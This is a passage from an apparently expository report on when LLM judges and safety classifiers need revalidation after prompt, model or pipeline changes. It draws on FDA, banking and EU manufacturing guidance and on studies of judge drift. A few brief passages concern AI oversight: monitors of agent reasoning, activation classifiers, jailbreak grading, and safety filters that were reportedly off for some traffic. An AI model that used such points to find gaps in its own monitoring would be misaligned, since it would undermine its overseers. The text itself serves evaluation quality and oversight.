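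A developer also has to record the decoding settings. In a pilot for *JudgeSense*, one wrong setting lowered a judge's agreement with itself to 86.4% and hid the entire effect of rewording the prompt. Nothing in the output indicated the mistake. Switching models can also force a change of settings. Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't accept a temperature setting, so it ran at the provider's default while the other 24 judges ran at temperature 0.

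How requests reach the model can matter more than how the instruction is worded. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 with the same items and instructions through direct calls and through an agent harness, which sent items in batches of 50 and didn't let them set the temperature. On coherence, the judge's agreement with itself was 99.8% through direct calls and 68.4% through the harness, while its agreement across wordings was 79.2% and 56.0%. ΔJSS, the difference between the two measures, shrank from −0.206 to −0.124, which would look like an improvement if reported alone. On factuality, agreement with itself fell only from 100% to 91%. The test covers one model and one harness and can't separate the effect of batching from that of temperature, but it shows that a validation through direct calls may not apply to the same judge inside an agent system.

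### Upgrading the judge's model

Yang and colleagues used four collections of human-labelled judgments to test a common assumption among developers, that a newer or larger judge will be at least as good as the old one. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model.

Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size brought a clear gain, and only on two of the four collections. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. No step between MiniMax releases made a statistically significant difference, and on the three collections of paired answers, no step changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points. The largest Qwen3 model scored slightly lower than the smallest on two collections, though the differences could be chance.

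No judge led on every benchmark. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar with 90.0%, MiniMax-M2.7 on the broader PandaLM collection with 85.7%, and mimo-v2-pro on a sample of users' votes from Chatbot Arena with 74.2%. A high rank on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge will do better than others on a company's own data.

The MiniMax result doesn't justify swapping one release for another without checking. Two releases with equal accuracy can still differ on many verdicts, and each collection contained at most about 2,000 examples, too few to rule out small changes in FPR.

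Stronger judges had weaker biases. On LLMBar, swapping the two answers changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. Adding meaningless padding to an answer affected 54.7% of the smallest model's verdicts and about 13% of the MiniMax models'. This is an improvement, but it also changes the evaluator's errors. If the old judge favoured long answers and the new one mostly doesn't, a chatbot that writes long answers will lose points after the upgrade even though its answers are the same.

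Upgrades can also make a judge less sensitive to wording, but they don't always. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded the instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 0.298 on coherence, and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash lost only 0.062. But Llama 4 Scout lost 0.330, about as much as the older Llama 3.1 8B. A prompt that a team tuned for its old judge may therefore be safer or riskier with the new one, and the team can't tell which from the model's release date.

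## How regulated industries decide when a change requires revalidation

An evaluator's pipeline can change in so many small ways that few developers could fully revalidate it after each change. Makers of medical devices and medicines have the same problem with their software, and so do banks with the statistical models they use to estimate risk. Their regulators have published guidance on which changes call for new evidence, how much evidence is enough, and who has to justify not collecting it.

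### Any change reopens the validation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and the software in them. Its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) treats software as validated when objective evidence shows that it consistently meets its users' needs. The manufacturer has to re-establish this status after any change, however small.

After every software change, the manufacturer first uses the requirements, design documents, code and earlier test plans to work out what the change could affect anywhere in the system. The FDA calls this regression analysis. It determines how much testing follows, so the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat every test each time. In the next step, regression testing, the manufacturer reruns tests that the software passed before the change and compares the new results with the old ones. It has to show that the change works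 and that it hasn't damaged parts of the software it wasn't meant to affect.

The FDA's evidence comes from 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998, of which it attributed 242 to software failures. In 192 of these 242 recalls, or 79%, a change made after the software's first release introduced the defect. Successful initial validation did not protect these devices from later changes. But recall counts leave out changes that went well, so they can't show how risky a typical change is. They also can't show how many of the 192 defects a new validation would have caught.

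The FDA also argues that software needs tighter control than hardware, though managers may think it needs less because it is quick and easy to change. Software fails without warning instead of wearing out gradually like a machine part, and code that follows different paths for different inputs can hide a defect until long after release. An edit that looks insignificant can also cause serious faults elsewhere in the program. Small edits can affect evaluators too. In the policy experiments described in the previous section, irrelevant version numbers and review notes changed some judges' verdicts.

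Revalidation takes less work if the manufacturer has archived its test cases and results, because it can rerun the tests and look for differences. The FDA warns that revalidation can become much more expensive without this archive. Clear records of how the parts of a program depend on each other also help, because they let the manufacturer rule out effects on some parts without testing them.

### When a change has to go back to the regulator

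Many medical devices reach the US market through a premarket notification called a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. If the manufacturer later changes the software, it must decide whether to submit a new notification. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) covers only this decision. The manufacturer must validate the changed software either way, and a new submission adds an outside review.

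The legal test is whether the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or substantially alters its intended use. Improvements count too, so a manufacturer that changes its software to make a device significantly safer will probably have to submit a new notification.

For other software changes, the FDA provides a flowchart. A "yes" to either of the first two questions in the table below means the manufacturer can usually record its reasoning and stop. A "yes" to any other question means the manufacturer probably has to submit. All the examples except the security patch with a side effect come from the guidance.

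| Question | Example of "yes" | Example of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change only strengthen security? | Encrypting a settings file and adding passcodes for remote users | A security patch that also affects how the device works |
| Does it only restore the specification of the last cleared version? | Stopping the software from cutting specimen number 12345%678 to 12345, which the specification never allowed | Fixing a fault by rewriting a wrong requirement and adding a database |
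| Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared version doesn't already control? | Adding a new measurement to a brain-activity monitor | Removing a measurement that customers did not use |
| Does it require a new or changed safeguard against significant harm? | Letting a surgical robot's instrument move further before a fault stops it | Calculating the movement better while keeping the same limit |
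| Could it significantly affect performance that matters for the intended use? | Speeding up a laboratory analyser by 20% with shorter chemical reactions | Speeding it up by 5% by moving samples faster |

A manufacturer can answer "yes" to the security question only after its analysis has found no other effect, so labeling a change a security fix isn't enough. The FDA also lists names people use for software changes, including "bug fix", "patch" and "tweak", and treats all such changes as design changes.

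Two faults that would look much the same to a user can lead to different answers to the question about restoring the specification. In both, a laboratory analyser merged new records about its chemicals with old ones. The first fault came from a coding error, and the repair brought the software back in line with its specification. The second came from a mistake in the written requirement, so the manufacturer had to rewrite the requirement and redesign the storage. That repair produces software that the FDA has never reviewed, so the manufacturer has to go on to the questions about risk.

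Those questions concern significant harm, which the FDA defines as death, permanent impairment, or an injury or impairment that needs professional medical treatment. The new measurement on the brain-activity monitor could lead to such harm because a wrong value could mislead a doctor. The monitor's existing safeguards cover errors in the old measurements but not in the new calculation.

A surgical robot that halts when its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount is a close parallel to a guardrail with an adjustable threshold. To reduce unnecessary halts, the manufacturer could let the tip of the instrument move further before the robot stops. Even if the manufacturer concludes from its own analysis that the wider limit is safe, it must submit a new notification to the FDA because it has loosened a safeguard, and a real fault could now move the tip further before the robot reacts.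 The manufacturer could instead improve the calculation so that brief disturbances no longer stop the robot, and keep the same limit on the tip's movement. The FDA doesn't treat this as loosening a safeguard and doesn't require a submission on that ground, because the robot still catches every real fault that it caught before.

Another example is an alarm for life-threatening heart rhythms in intensive care. When the manufacturer revises the detection algorithm, the revision changes how many dangerous rhythms the alarm catches and how often it sounds for harmless ones. The FDA requires a new submission even though the manufacturer considers the revision an improvement.

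The amount of altered code is a poor guide to whether a change requires a new FDA submission. A new company logo may require edits to many parts of a program without any effect on patients. A complete rewrite of a core algorithm may require a new submission even if the manufacturer claims that performance and risks are unchanged. The FDA also suggests that a supposedly technical change may be larger than it seemed if the manufacturer has to rewrite many of its test scripts.

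### Comparing with the last cleared version

Several of the principles behind the flowchart apply beyond medical devices. The most useful is the FDA's requirement that a manufacturer compare its changed device with the most recently cleared version, not the version in use just before the change. A manufacturer may make many changes that need no submission on their own, but must submit once their cumulative effect crosses the threshold.

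Suppose a company accepts any change to its evaluator that lowers the TPR by no more than two percentage points from the previous version. It makes six changes that each lower the TPR by 1.5 points. Every change passes, and the TPR falls from 0.90 to 0.81. With an FPR of 0.05 and a true harm rate of 10%, the correction formula with the old error rates would give an estimated harm rate of 8.9%. If the company had compared each version with the originally validated version, the second change would have failed because the total loss had reached three points.

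Comparing only neighbouring versions also makes small losses hard to notice. In a fresh sample of 100 harmful items, chance typically moves a measured TPR of 0.90 by about three points, so a real loss of 1.5 points would look like noise each time. The total loss of nine points would be much easier to detect.

The baseline changes only when the regulator clears a new version. For an evaluator, the closest equivalent is the last configuration the developer validated against human labels.

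When a manufacturer makes several changes at once, the FDA asks it to assess each one separately and then all of them together. Separate assessments can reveal a harmful change whose effect is hidden by another, while the joint assessment can reveal problems that no single change causes. For example, a judge's model might accept 8,000 tokens, with 1,000 taken up by the instruction and up to 6,000 by the text being judged. Adding examples that lengthen the instruction to 1,900 tokens is safe, because the total is at most 7,900. Switching to a cheaper model with a 7,000-token limit is also safe if the instruction stays at 1,000 tokens. But making both changes would cut 900 tokens from the longest text.

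If only one of several changes requires a new submission, the manufacturer can release the others immediately, as long as they don't depend on that change. The manufacturer still has to document them and describe them in the later submission.

Manufacturers also have to look for unintended effects. In the FDA's example, upgrading a device's operating system can disturb the programs that control its hardware or require updates to other components.

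If the risk assessment finds that a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer must submit even if the changed device passes all its routine tests. If the assessment finds no such risk but a routine test produces an unexpected result, the manufacturer must reconsider whether to submit.

This strictness seems reasonable even though a test is usually better evidence than a prediction. Routine tests cover the problems that people expected when they wrote them, and a new risk may lie elsewhere. The FDA warned in its 2002 guidance that a test that finds no errors may have been superficial. For example, tests on ordinary text did not reveal that Mady and colleagues' AI-text detector would fail on disguised characters without run-time normalization.

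The FDA also tells manufacturers to judge software risk by the severity of the harm alone if they can't estimate its overall probability, although risk is usually defined by both. Software failures are systematic, meaning a faulty program tends to fail whenever the conditions for the fault arise, and traditional statistics can't predict how often that will be.

### Changes approved in advance

Under the ordinary rules, a manufacturer that regularly retrains the model in an AI device might need a new submission for each version, because each could significantly affect performance. To avoid this, the manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing the changes it intends to make. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without applying again. Such plans may be especially useful for devices designed to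 evolve, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024).

The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The manufacturer therefore still validates every new version but no longer needs a separate decision from the regulator each time.

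Writing the test before making the change also gives a team less room to excuse a disappointing result or look for a measure on which the new version does better, because the plan already fixes the test data and the pass mark. Both are tempting after weeks of work on a new version. However, a plan is of little use for what nobody foresaw, such as a supplier replacing a model without notice or a planned update having an effect that the impact assessment did not consider.

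### Effort in proportion to risk

The FDA has separate guidance for software that manufacturers use to make devices and check their quality. An evaluator is more like this software than like the software inside a device, because it also checks what another system produces. The guidance, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (February 2026), replaced a September 2025 version and the section of the 2002 guidance that covered this software. It explicitly includes AI tools. Manufacturers must validate and revalidate such software in proportion to the risk of its use.

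The decision depends mainly on what would happen if a function failed. The FDA uses the term "high process risk" when the failure could lead to a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety, even if the failure is unlikely. For instance, a power cut may be improbable on any given day, but a manufacturer can foresee that one will happen at some point.

Software generally carries a high process risk if it decides whether a product is acceptable with little or no human review, but not if it only collects data for people to review. The FDA gives the example of a program that orders materials and delivers them to the production line. If a qualified person checks the materials before use, that person should reject a wrong delivery, and the manufacturer can rate the risk as intermediate. If the program also does the checking, the wrong materials could end up in a finished device, so the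 risk is high.

By this reasoning, a guardrail that blocks answers automatically needs stronger evidence than a judge whose verdicts people review. But human review protects only against the errors that reviewers see. The person on the production line sees every delivery, whereas a company's reviewers may read only the answers that its evaluator flags. They can then correct false alarms but never see the harmful answers that the evaluator missed.

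Higher-risk functions call for more rigorous tests and records. For these, a manufacturer may write out each test step and the expected result in advance. For other functions, an experienced tester may instead try things that could go wrong. The FDA doesn't make this division rigid. In each case, it recommends recording the intended use, the risk analysis, the tests, any problems, the conclusion, and who did the work and when. In the FDA's example, a tester checks a spreadsheet used to monitor defects and finds that typing text into a number field causes an error. The manufacturer adds a rule that accepts only numbers, repeats the test, and records all this in less than a page.

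Manufacturers can also do less testing before release if they can detect faults afterwards. The FDA's reasons for reducing testing include continuous monitoring, later inspection of the product and a supplier's own tests. This works only if the monitoring would reveal the fault. In the opening case, a dashboard showing the share of items flagged would not have revealed the loss of TPR, because the falling harm rate would have looked like an improvement.

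US banks follow similar principles for models that turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. In April 2026, three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) introduces. Under the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the timing and nature of validation depend on how often and how extensively a model changes, as well as its purpose and method, the limits of the data and other practical constraints. The guidance does not require revalidation after every change.

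A bank is supposed to spend most of its effort on the models that matter most. A model's importance depends on what it is for and how heavily the bank's decisions rely on its output. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to keep the model on a list and watch for signs that it is becoming more important. Using a model for a new purpose calls for further analysis even if nobody has changed the model. The same applies to models from outside suppliers, which the bank should validate and monitor even when it can't inspect their code.

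The Federal Reserve also lets a bank with an urgent need use a model before validation is complete. The bank should then tell the people who rely on the model about its limitations, and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A company that needs to block a new kind of attack within hours could deploy an unvalidated guardrail with the same precautions.

SR 26-2 is non-binding guidance, so supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls for these systems. The guidance therefore covers a conventional fraud classifier but not an LLM judge that does the same job.

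### Retesting unless there is a reason not to

The European Commission and PIC/S, an organisation of medicines inspectorates, have proposed a stricter rule for AI in medicine factories. Their draft addition to the rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers AI models in critical uses, such as a system that accepts or rejects products. Under PIC/S's draft, *Annex 22*, a company would have to document any change to the model, the system around it or the process in which it is used, and assess whether the model needs a new test. The company would have to "fully" justify any decision not to retest. Retesting would need no such justification, so it is in effect the default.

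The rule also covers changes to the physical objects that a model examines. Suppose a camera system looks for cracks in glass vials, and the factory switches to a supplier whose glass is slightly tinted. The images change even though the camera, software and model don't, so the factory has to consider testing the system again. The equivalent for an evaluator would be a change in the writing style of the chatbot it evaluates.

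Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them. Companies must therefore take steps to detect unauthorized changes and regularly check the model's performance, which could decline after a change as simple as different lighting. They must also define measures of drift and use them to monitor whether inputs are still within the range for which they tested the model. To make this possible, PIC/S requires them to describe the expected inputs before testing, including rare variations, and to divide them into subgroups where relevant, for example by site, equipment or type of defect.

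The draft would also require a company to specify any pre-processing of its test data in advance and explain why that pre-processing represents the conditions of actual use. This would rule out the mismatch described earlier, in which a developer validates an evaluator on cleaned text and then runs it on raw text.

*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, published in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a case in which a change went unnoticed because the model stayed the same. The consultant Sachin Bhandari advised a company whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. There it rated every problem as low or medium, because the reports lacked words such as "sterile" that it associated with high risk. The quality team approved each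 rating because each looked reasonable on its own. The reviewers noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of ratings by site.

The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before it uses the tool at any site absent from the training data. This account comes from one consultant and gives no error rates, but the fault resembles the results on unfamiliar inputs in earlier sections. The case also shows a weakness of human review, because people who check one plausible verdict at a time may not notice that the verdicts as a whole are biased.

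The draft applies only to models that don't learn during use and always return the same output for the same input. It says that companies should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications, which would prevent an LLM judge from making critical decisions. In less critical applications, it says that a qualified person should remain responsible for checking the output.

That exclusion may not last. The consultation on the draft, which ran from July to October 2025, showed some support for allowing generative AI. In Cell & Gene (2026), Cuddy of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) described the feedback as favouring rules based on risk and use over rules based on the type of technology. The text drew about 1,300 comments and was still a draft in early November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The EMA had expected a final version by the end of 2026, but its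 *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027.

The EMA invited experts to a workshop on the subject in the summer of 2026. In its *Good manufacturing practice* announcement, the agency asked how guardrails can remain effective when the model beneath them changes, and which controls would keep their performance validated over time. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. The agency is still considering whether to change the draft, so companies can't yet rely on either outcome.

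### Retesting by default or by risk

In practice the two approaches overlap. A European factory could skip a retest if it had a good justification, and a US manufacturer has to analyse even a low-risk change. The approaches differ most when nobody is sure what a change will do. A manufacturer that retests by default would then run the test, while one following a risk-based rule would test thoroughly only if somebody recognised the risk.

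The main argument for retesting by default is that a risk rating can contain the same mistake as the change. In the opening case, the engineer removed links and names because they seemed irrelevant to whether an answer was harmful. The same engineer would probably have rated the change low-risk for the same reason. A retest on labelled items that included fake links would have revealed the problem even if nobody had suspected it.

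Retesting by default also has drawbacks. If every edit requires a long procedure, a team may postpone security fixes or release changes in batches, which makes it harder to find the cause of a fault. Device manufacturers told the FDA that they wanted a more flexible approach to validation because software changes quickly. A fixed retest can also give false confidence. For example, test items that contain no links can't show the effect of removing links. The FDA's 2002 approach addresses this by requiring people to work out what a change could affect before they choose the tests.

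The recall figures support checking software after a change, but they can't show which approach prevents more faults. For evaluators, the choice depends partly on the cost of retesting. If a company changes its pipeline twice a week and each validation needs 400 new human labels, retesting after every change would require more than 40,000 labels a year. But many changes leave the old labels valid, so the company can run the new configuration on stored items and pay only for computing. Retesting by default is realistic for these changes, but the company has to consider risk when deciding whether to collect new labels.

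### Where the analogy with evaluators is weak

A medical device has a cleared version on record, and an outside authority decides whether a significantly changed version may replace it. AI developers usually have neither for their evaluators. They must choose their own baseline and record what they validated, and the people who want a change often also decide whether it needs a test. The FDA warns that validating one's own work is extremely difficult, and recommends reviewers who did not take part in the design. A small company without a separate quality team can ask a colleague from another project to do the review.

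Device manufacturers also tend to know what they have changed. The FDA expects them to know the versions of all the outside software in their devices. A developer who uses an LLM judge through a provider often can't know the judge's version, because the provider may change the judge without notice. Rules that apply only after a known change don't help in this situation, so the developer has to rely on monitoring.

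Anyone with access can reword an evaluator's prompt in a minute, so changes are frequent and a formal decision about each one can seem excessive. But developers can also run thousands of stored texts through both versions in an afternoon and count the verdicts that change, whereas a device manufacturer may need laboratory work or patients to find out what a change does. The FDA's advice to judge a risk by severity alone therefore applies less often to evaluators, because developers can estimate how frequently verdicts change on the inputs they have.

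Regression analysis is harder to transfer. It assumes that developers can trace how one part of a program affects another, which is easier when the program consists of separate modules. The FDA points out that code without such boundaries carries a greater risk of unintended effects. Tracing works for the cleaning step, the template and the parser, which are ordinary software, but it doesn't work well for the judge's model. Nobody could have predicted from reading a policy that moving its exceptions to the front would flip some judges' verdicts. An analysis can suggest which items to test, but developers have to measure the effect of changes to the prompt or model.

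Ordinary regression tests also rely on unchanged software giving the same result each time, so that any difference can be attributed to the change. Many LLM judges give different results even when nothing has changed, so a developer has to compare any difference with the repeat baseline. The rules therefore suit a trained classifier with fixed weights better than an LLM judge, and the European draft and the US bank guidance currently exclude LLM judges.

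Finally, a regression test needs a correct answer. The FDA calls the expected result an essential part of every test case and wants it defined in advance. PIC/S asks for highly accurate test labels, which several experts or a laboratory test might confirm. A crack in a vial is either there or not, but reasonable people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful or a summary is coherent. If two groups of labellers disagree on 10% of a company's test items, a new judge may score better than the old one against one group's labels and worse against the other's.

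## Deciding which evaluator changes require revalidation

The regulators' rules leave an evaluator's developers to decide quickly whether its earlier error rates still apply after someone edits a prompt or updates a redaction tool. In the procedure below, the team keeps a detailed record at validation, compares every change with that record, and chooses one of four responses. The procedure combines the regulators' rules with the experiments on evaluators. It is not an existing standard, and its numerical limits are only examples.

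### The validation record

A developer can't tell what has changed without knowing what they validated. The table shows what the company in the opening case could have written down in spring.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Monthly estimate of the harm rate; doesn't block answers; lowest acceptable TPR 0.88 |
| Input population | English answers from the consumer app in March; excludes business customers |
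| Label definition | Harm policy, version 4, with the instructions for labellers |
| Pipeline versions | Cleaning code, prompt template, dated model name, date of access, temperature, token limit, parser and its rule for unreadable replies |
| Threshold | A score of 0.5 or more counts as harmful |
| Rendered inputs | Raw text and rendered input of all 200 labelled items |
| Results | TPR 0.90 (90 of 100), FPR 0.05 (5 of 100), the verdict on each item, and a repeat baseline of 98% |

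The documentation scheme by Chehbouni and colleagues covers much of this. Its 45 questions include ones about the judge's version and date of access, the prompt's structure, how the final score is computed, and any plans for maintaining or retiring the judge. Another is whether the developer changed the evaluation criteria after tuning the judge. Such a change is easy to overlook, and a team that adjusts its criteria until the judge performs well may end up with human labels that follow the old criteria. The scheme doesn't include a sample of rendered inputs, so a developer who uses it should add one.

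The sample has to be readable text, because in the case of the missing tool calls the hashes matched even though the text was incomplete. It should include texts that each pipeline step will alter, such as those with links, names, quotations or disguised characters, and some that exceed the length limit. If privacy rules forbid keeping real conversations, the developer can write artificial conversations with invented names and account numbers.

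The entry for the input population should list where the evaluator runs and where it doesn't, because a classifier's error rates don't cover conversations that never reach it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February, did not account for the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic later raised its assessment of what the risk had been in February from "very low" to "low".

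Results also need a link to the configuration that produced them. When Anthropic changed how some safeguards for Claude Fable 5 behave, it rewrote the affected parts of the system card. It kept descriptions of the earlier safeguards where its model welfare work needed them as context, and marked those places. Without such notes, a reader would connect old findings with safeguards that didn't exist at the time.

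### Comparing a change with the record

After a change, the developer runs the stored raw texts through the new cleaning step and template and compares the results with the stored rendered inputs, character by character. If a classifier receives computed features instead of text, the developer compares the features. The comparison requires no judge calls or human labels, so the developer can also run it on a full day of live traffic, which will contain formats that a sample of 200 items lacks.

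If the rendered inputs, model, settings, parser and threshold are all identical, verdicts on the same texts can differ only because of the judge's own noise. But this comparison can't detect changes outside the pipeline. For example, if the company replaces its chatbot's model, the stored answers still come from the old model, so the comparison will show no change. The developer must also check whether the input population, the label definition and the intended use still match the record.

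A new use can make an old validation inadequate even if no error rate has changed. OpenAI reports jailbreak results for attackers who may try many times, counting the model as successful only if it resists every attempt, and points out that the grader must then be robust too. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers may be acceptable for estimating a harm rate of 10%. But if an attacker makes 100 attempts and the model answers all of them harmlessly, that grader will flag at least one answer with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming its errors are independent.

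### Four responses

| Response | When to choose it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Document only | Rendered inputs, model, settings, parser and threshold are identical, and the population, labels and use still match | Records the change and the comparison |
| Paired replay | The rendered input, settings or parser changed, but nobody intends the change to affect verdicts | Runs the same raw items through both configurations and counts flips |
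| Partial revalidation | The change affects an identifiable group of items, or a replay finds more flips than the repeat baseline explains | Measures error rates on labelled items from the affected group |
| Full revalidation | The label has a new meaning, the inputs come from a new population, the change removes evidence that the rubric relies on, the judge has a new model, or the evaluator has a new high-stakes use | Measures all error rates again, as for a new evaluator |

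A paired replay needs no labels, so it shows only whether a supposedly neutral change is neutral. It can't reveal errors that both configurations make. If a change is supposed to alter verdicts, the developer already knows that some will flip and needs labels to learn whether the new verdicts are right.

Full revalidation usually requires new human labels only if the label's meaning or the input population has changed. If only the judge's model has changed, the developer can test the new judge on the old labelled items, except any used to tune the new prompt, because the judge will probably do better on those than on fresh ones.

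### Eight changes

The table applies these rules to a judge that checks a chatbot's answers for several kinds of harm, including fraud.

| Change | What no longer matches | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix to the log viewer | Nothing | Document only | The viewer displays verdicts that the pipeline has already recorded |
| New personal-data redactor | Rendered inputs that contain personal data | Partial; full if it removes details the rubric relies on | Two redactors can delete different evidence from the same text |
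| Halved length limit | Rendered inputs above the new limit | Partial, on long items | Short texts reach the judge unchanged, but long ones may lose the harmful part |
| Filter that strips suspected instructions | Rendered inputs with suspicious sentences | Full if the rubric covers attempts to manipulate AI systems; otherwise partial | The deleted sentence may be the violation |
| Typo fix in the judge's prompt | A few characters in every rendered input | Paired replay | The standard is the same, but trivial edits have flipped verdicts |
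| New rubric category | Label definition and prompt | Full, with new labels | Nobody has checked the old items for the new kind of harm |
| New model under test | Input population | Full, with new labels | The judge's error rates can differ between models |
| Moved model alias | The judge's model | Full, with the stored labels | The same code now calls a different judge |

Fixing the bug in the log viewer doesn't affect the judge's verdicts. But if the bug hid the end of long texts and the labellers read their items in that viewer, they labelled incomplete answers, and those labels need rechecking.

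After the length limit is halved, the developer needs labelled items only for the long answers, meaning those that exceed the new limit, but has to know what share of harmful answers they make up. Suppose that share is 20%. In spring, the judge caught 91% of the short harmful answers and 86% of the long ones, so its TPR was 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.86 = 0.90. The 91% still applies because the rendered inputs of the short answers haven't changed. If the judge now catches only 50% of the long ones, its TPR is 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.50, or about 0.83.

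When a rubric gains a new category, people can often keep the old labels and check the items only for the new category. The judge still has to run on every item, because the longer prompt may change its verdicts on the old categories too.

A new model under test is the easiest change to miss, because nothing in the pipeline changes. *PromptOps* (2026) calls the resulting loss of agreement with human judgment "judge drift" and stresses that it can occur even when the judge stays the same. Some evaluators can't be transferred to a new model. For example, OpenAI uses classifiers that monitor a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing an answer. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each one, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

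### Why a new judge model needs full revalidation

When an alias moves to a newer model version, the new judge may not be simply better or a little stricter than the old one, even if the change looks like a minor upgrade. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama on two collections of search results. With the same prompt, newer versions did not consistently judge relevance better than older ones.

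Zhang and Yang used neighbouring versions of three open judges to score machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen gave higher scores than its predecessor, by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma gave lower scores on 48 selected proposals, but on a broader set the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, so the pipeline still produced scores, but they hardly distinguished good proposals from bad ones.

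Routine checks would not have revealed the Mistral failure. In Zhang and Yang's check, the parser read every reply, and the judge wrote a specific explanation for each proposal before giving nearly all of them the same score. The same version could still tell good work from bad on 48 code reviews. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in its scores but had no effect on the older version. A test showing that a prompt edit was harmless with the old judge therefore would not have shown whether it was harmless with the new one.

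Zhang and Yang recommend a different remedy for each problem with a new judge. If the new judge is uniformly stricter or more lenient, the developer can convert its scores to the old scale. If it ranks the items differently, no conversion can restore the old order, so the developer has to rescore the old items or keep the old judge. If it gives most items the same score, the developer should not use it for that task.

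A small test set can reveal the kind of fault but give a poor estimate of its size. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 placed 12.5% of the 48 selected proposals on opposite sides of the decision boundary, compared with 33% of a larger set. Converting the scores reduced the disagreement in the larger set to 19%, so adjusting the threshold after an upgrade would have removed less than half of it.

### Small losses that add up

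As with medical devices, the baseline should stay fixed until the next validation. Suppose a company accepts a change if it lowers the true positive rate by no more than two percentage points, and makes five changes that each lower it by one point. If the company compares each change only with the version before it, it will accept all five, and the rate will fall by five points in total.

| Configuration | TPR | Loss against the previous version | Loss against the validated version |
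|---|---|---|---|
| Validated in spring | 0.90 | | |
| New redactor | 0.89 | 1 point: pass | 1 point: pass |
| Typo fix | 0.88 | 1 point: pass | 2 points: pass |
| New placeholder for links | 0.87 | 1 point: pass | 3 points: fail |
| Shorter length limit | 0.86 | 1 point: pass | 4 points: fail |
| New output format | 0.85 | 1 point: pass | 5 points: fail |

The third change already fails when compared with the validated version, although every change passed when compared with the version before it. If users receive 2,000 harmful answers a month, the number the evaluator misses rose from 200 in spring to 300 after the fifth change.

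The new redactor lowered the TPR as much as the new placeholder did, so the failure at the third change doesn't mean that the placeholder is worse. The company can undo whichever change it needs least, or it can revalidate the evaluator and accept the lower TPR. But accepting the lower figure creates a new baseline, from which the TPR could fall by another two points. The record should therefore include a lowest acceptable TPR based on the intended use. In the example record this limit is 0.88, so the company could not approve the third change by revalidating, however carefully it measured the loss.

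The same applies to paired replays. If five edits each flip 1% of verdicts beyond the repeat baseline, up to 5% may differ from the validated verdicts. The developer should compare each new configuration's verdicts with those stored from the validation, not only with last week's.

### Retesting everything or choosing by risk

Some papers leave no discretion over whether to revalidate after a provider updates its model. *Recursive Governance* (2026) covers monitors that compare an AI agent's reasoning with a baseline recorded at validation. When the provider releases a new version of the agent's model, the paper requires the organisation to suspend the agent immediately, discard the baseline and validate again, with no exceptions for the two highest risk tiers. The paper's reason is that an organisation's change control doesn't register a provider's release as a change, so the monitor would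 keep using an outdated baseline. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also recommends revalidating a judge whenever the provider updates its model.

A fixed rule also protects against the mistaken risk ratings described in the previous section. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* notes that teams often treat prompt edits as "non-functional", although the judge's scores in its own test changed sharply after such edits. A claim that nothing relevant has changed is also a strong one, because it has to be true of every kind of input. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes this point about Anthropic's decision not to write a new Risk Report for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's reason was that the model did not advance capabilities beyond those of Claude Mythos Preview. The paper argues that this would require Opus 4.8 to be no more capable in any relevant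 respect, but it had done better on two biological and chemical tests. Anthropic discounted those two results, so the disagreement is partly about how much they matter.

Retesting after every change takes a lot of work if it requires new labels. If three people each spend two minutes labeling each of 400 items, one validation takes 40 hours. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* warns that redesigning and revalidating a prompt after every model update removes one of the main attractions of using LLM judges. Frequent tests also produce false alarms. If a test wrongly fails 5% of harmless changes, a team that makes 100 such changes a year will investigate about five of them unnecessarily, and may start to ignore failures.

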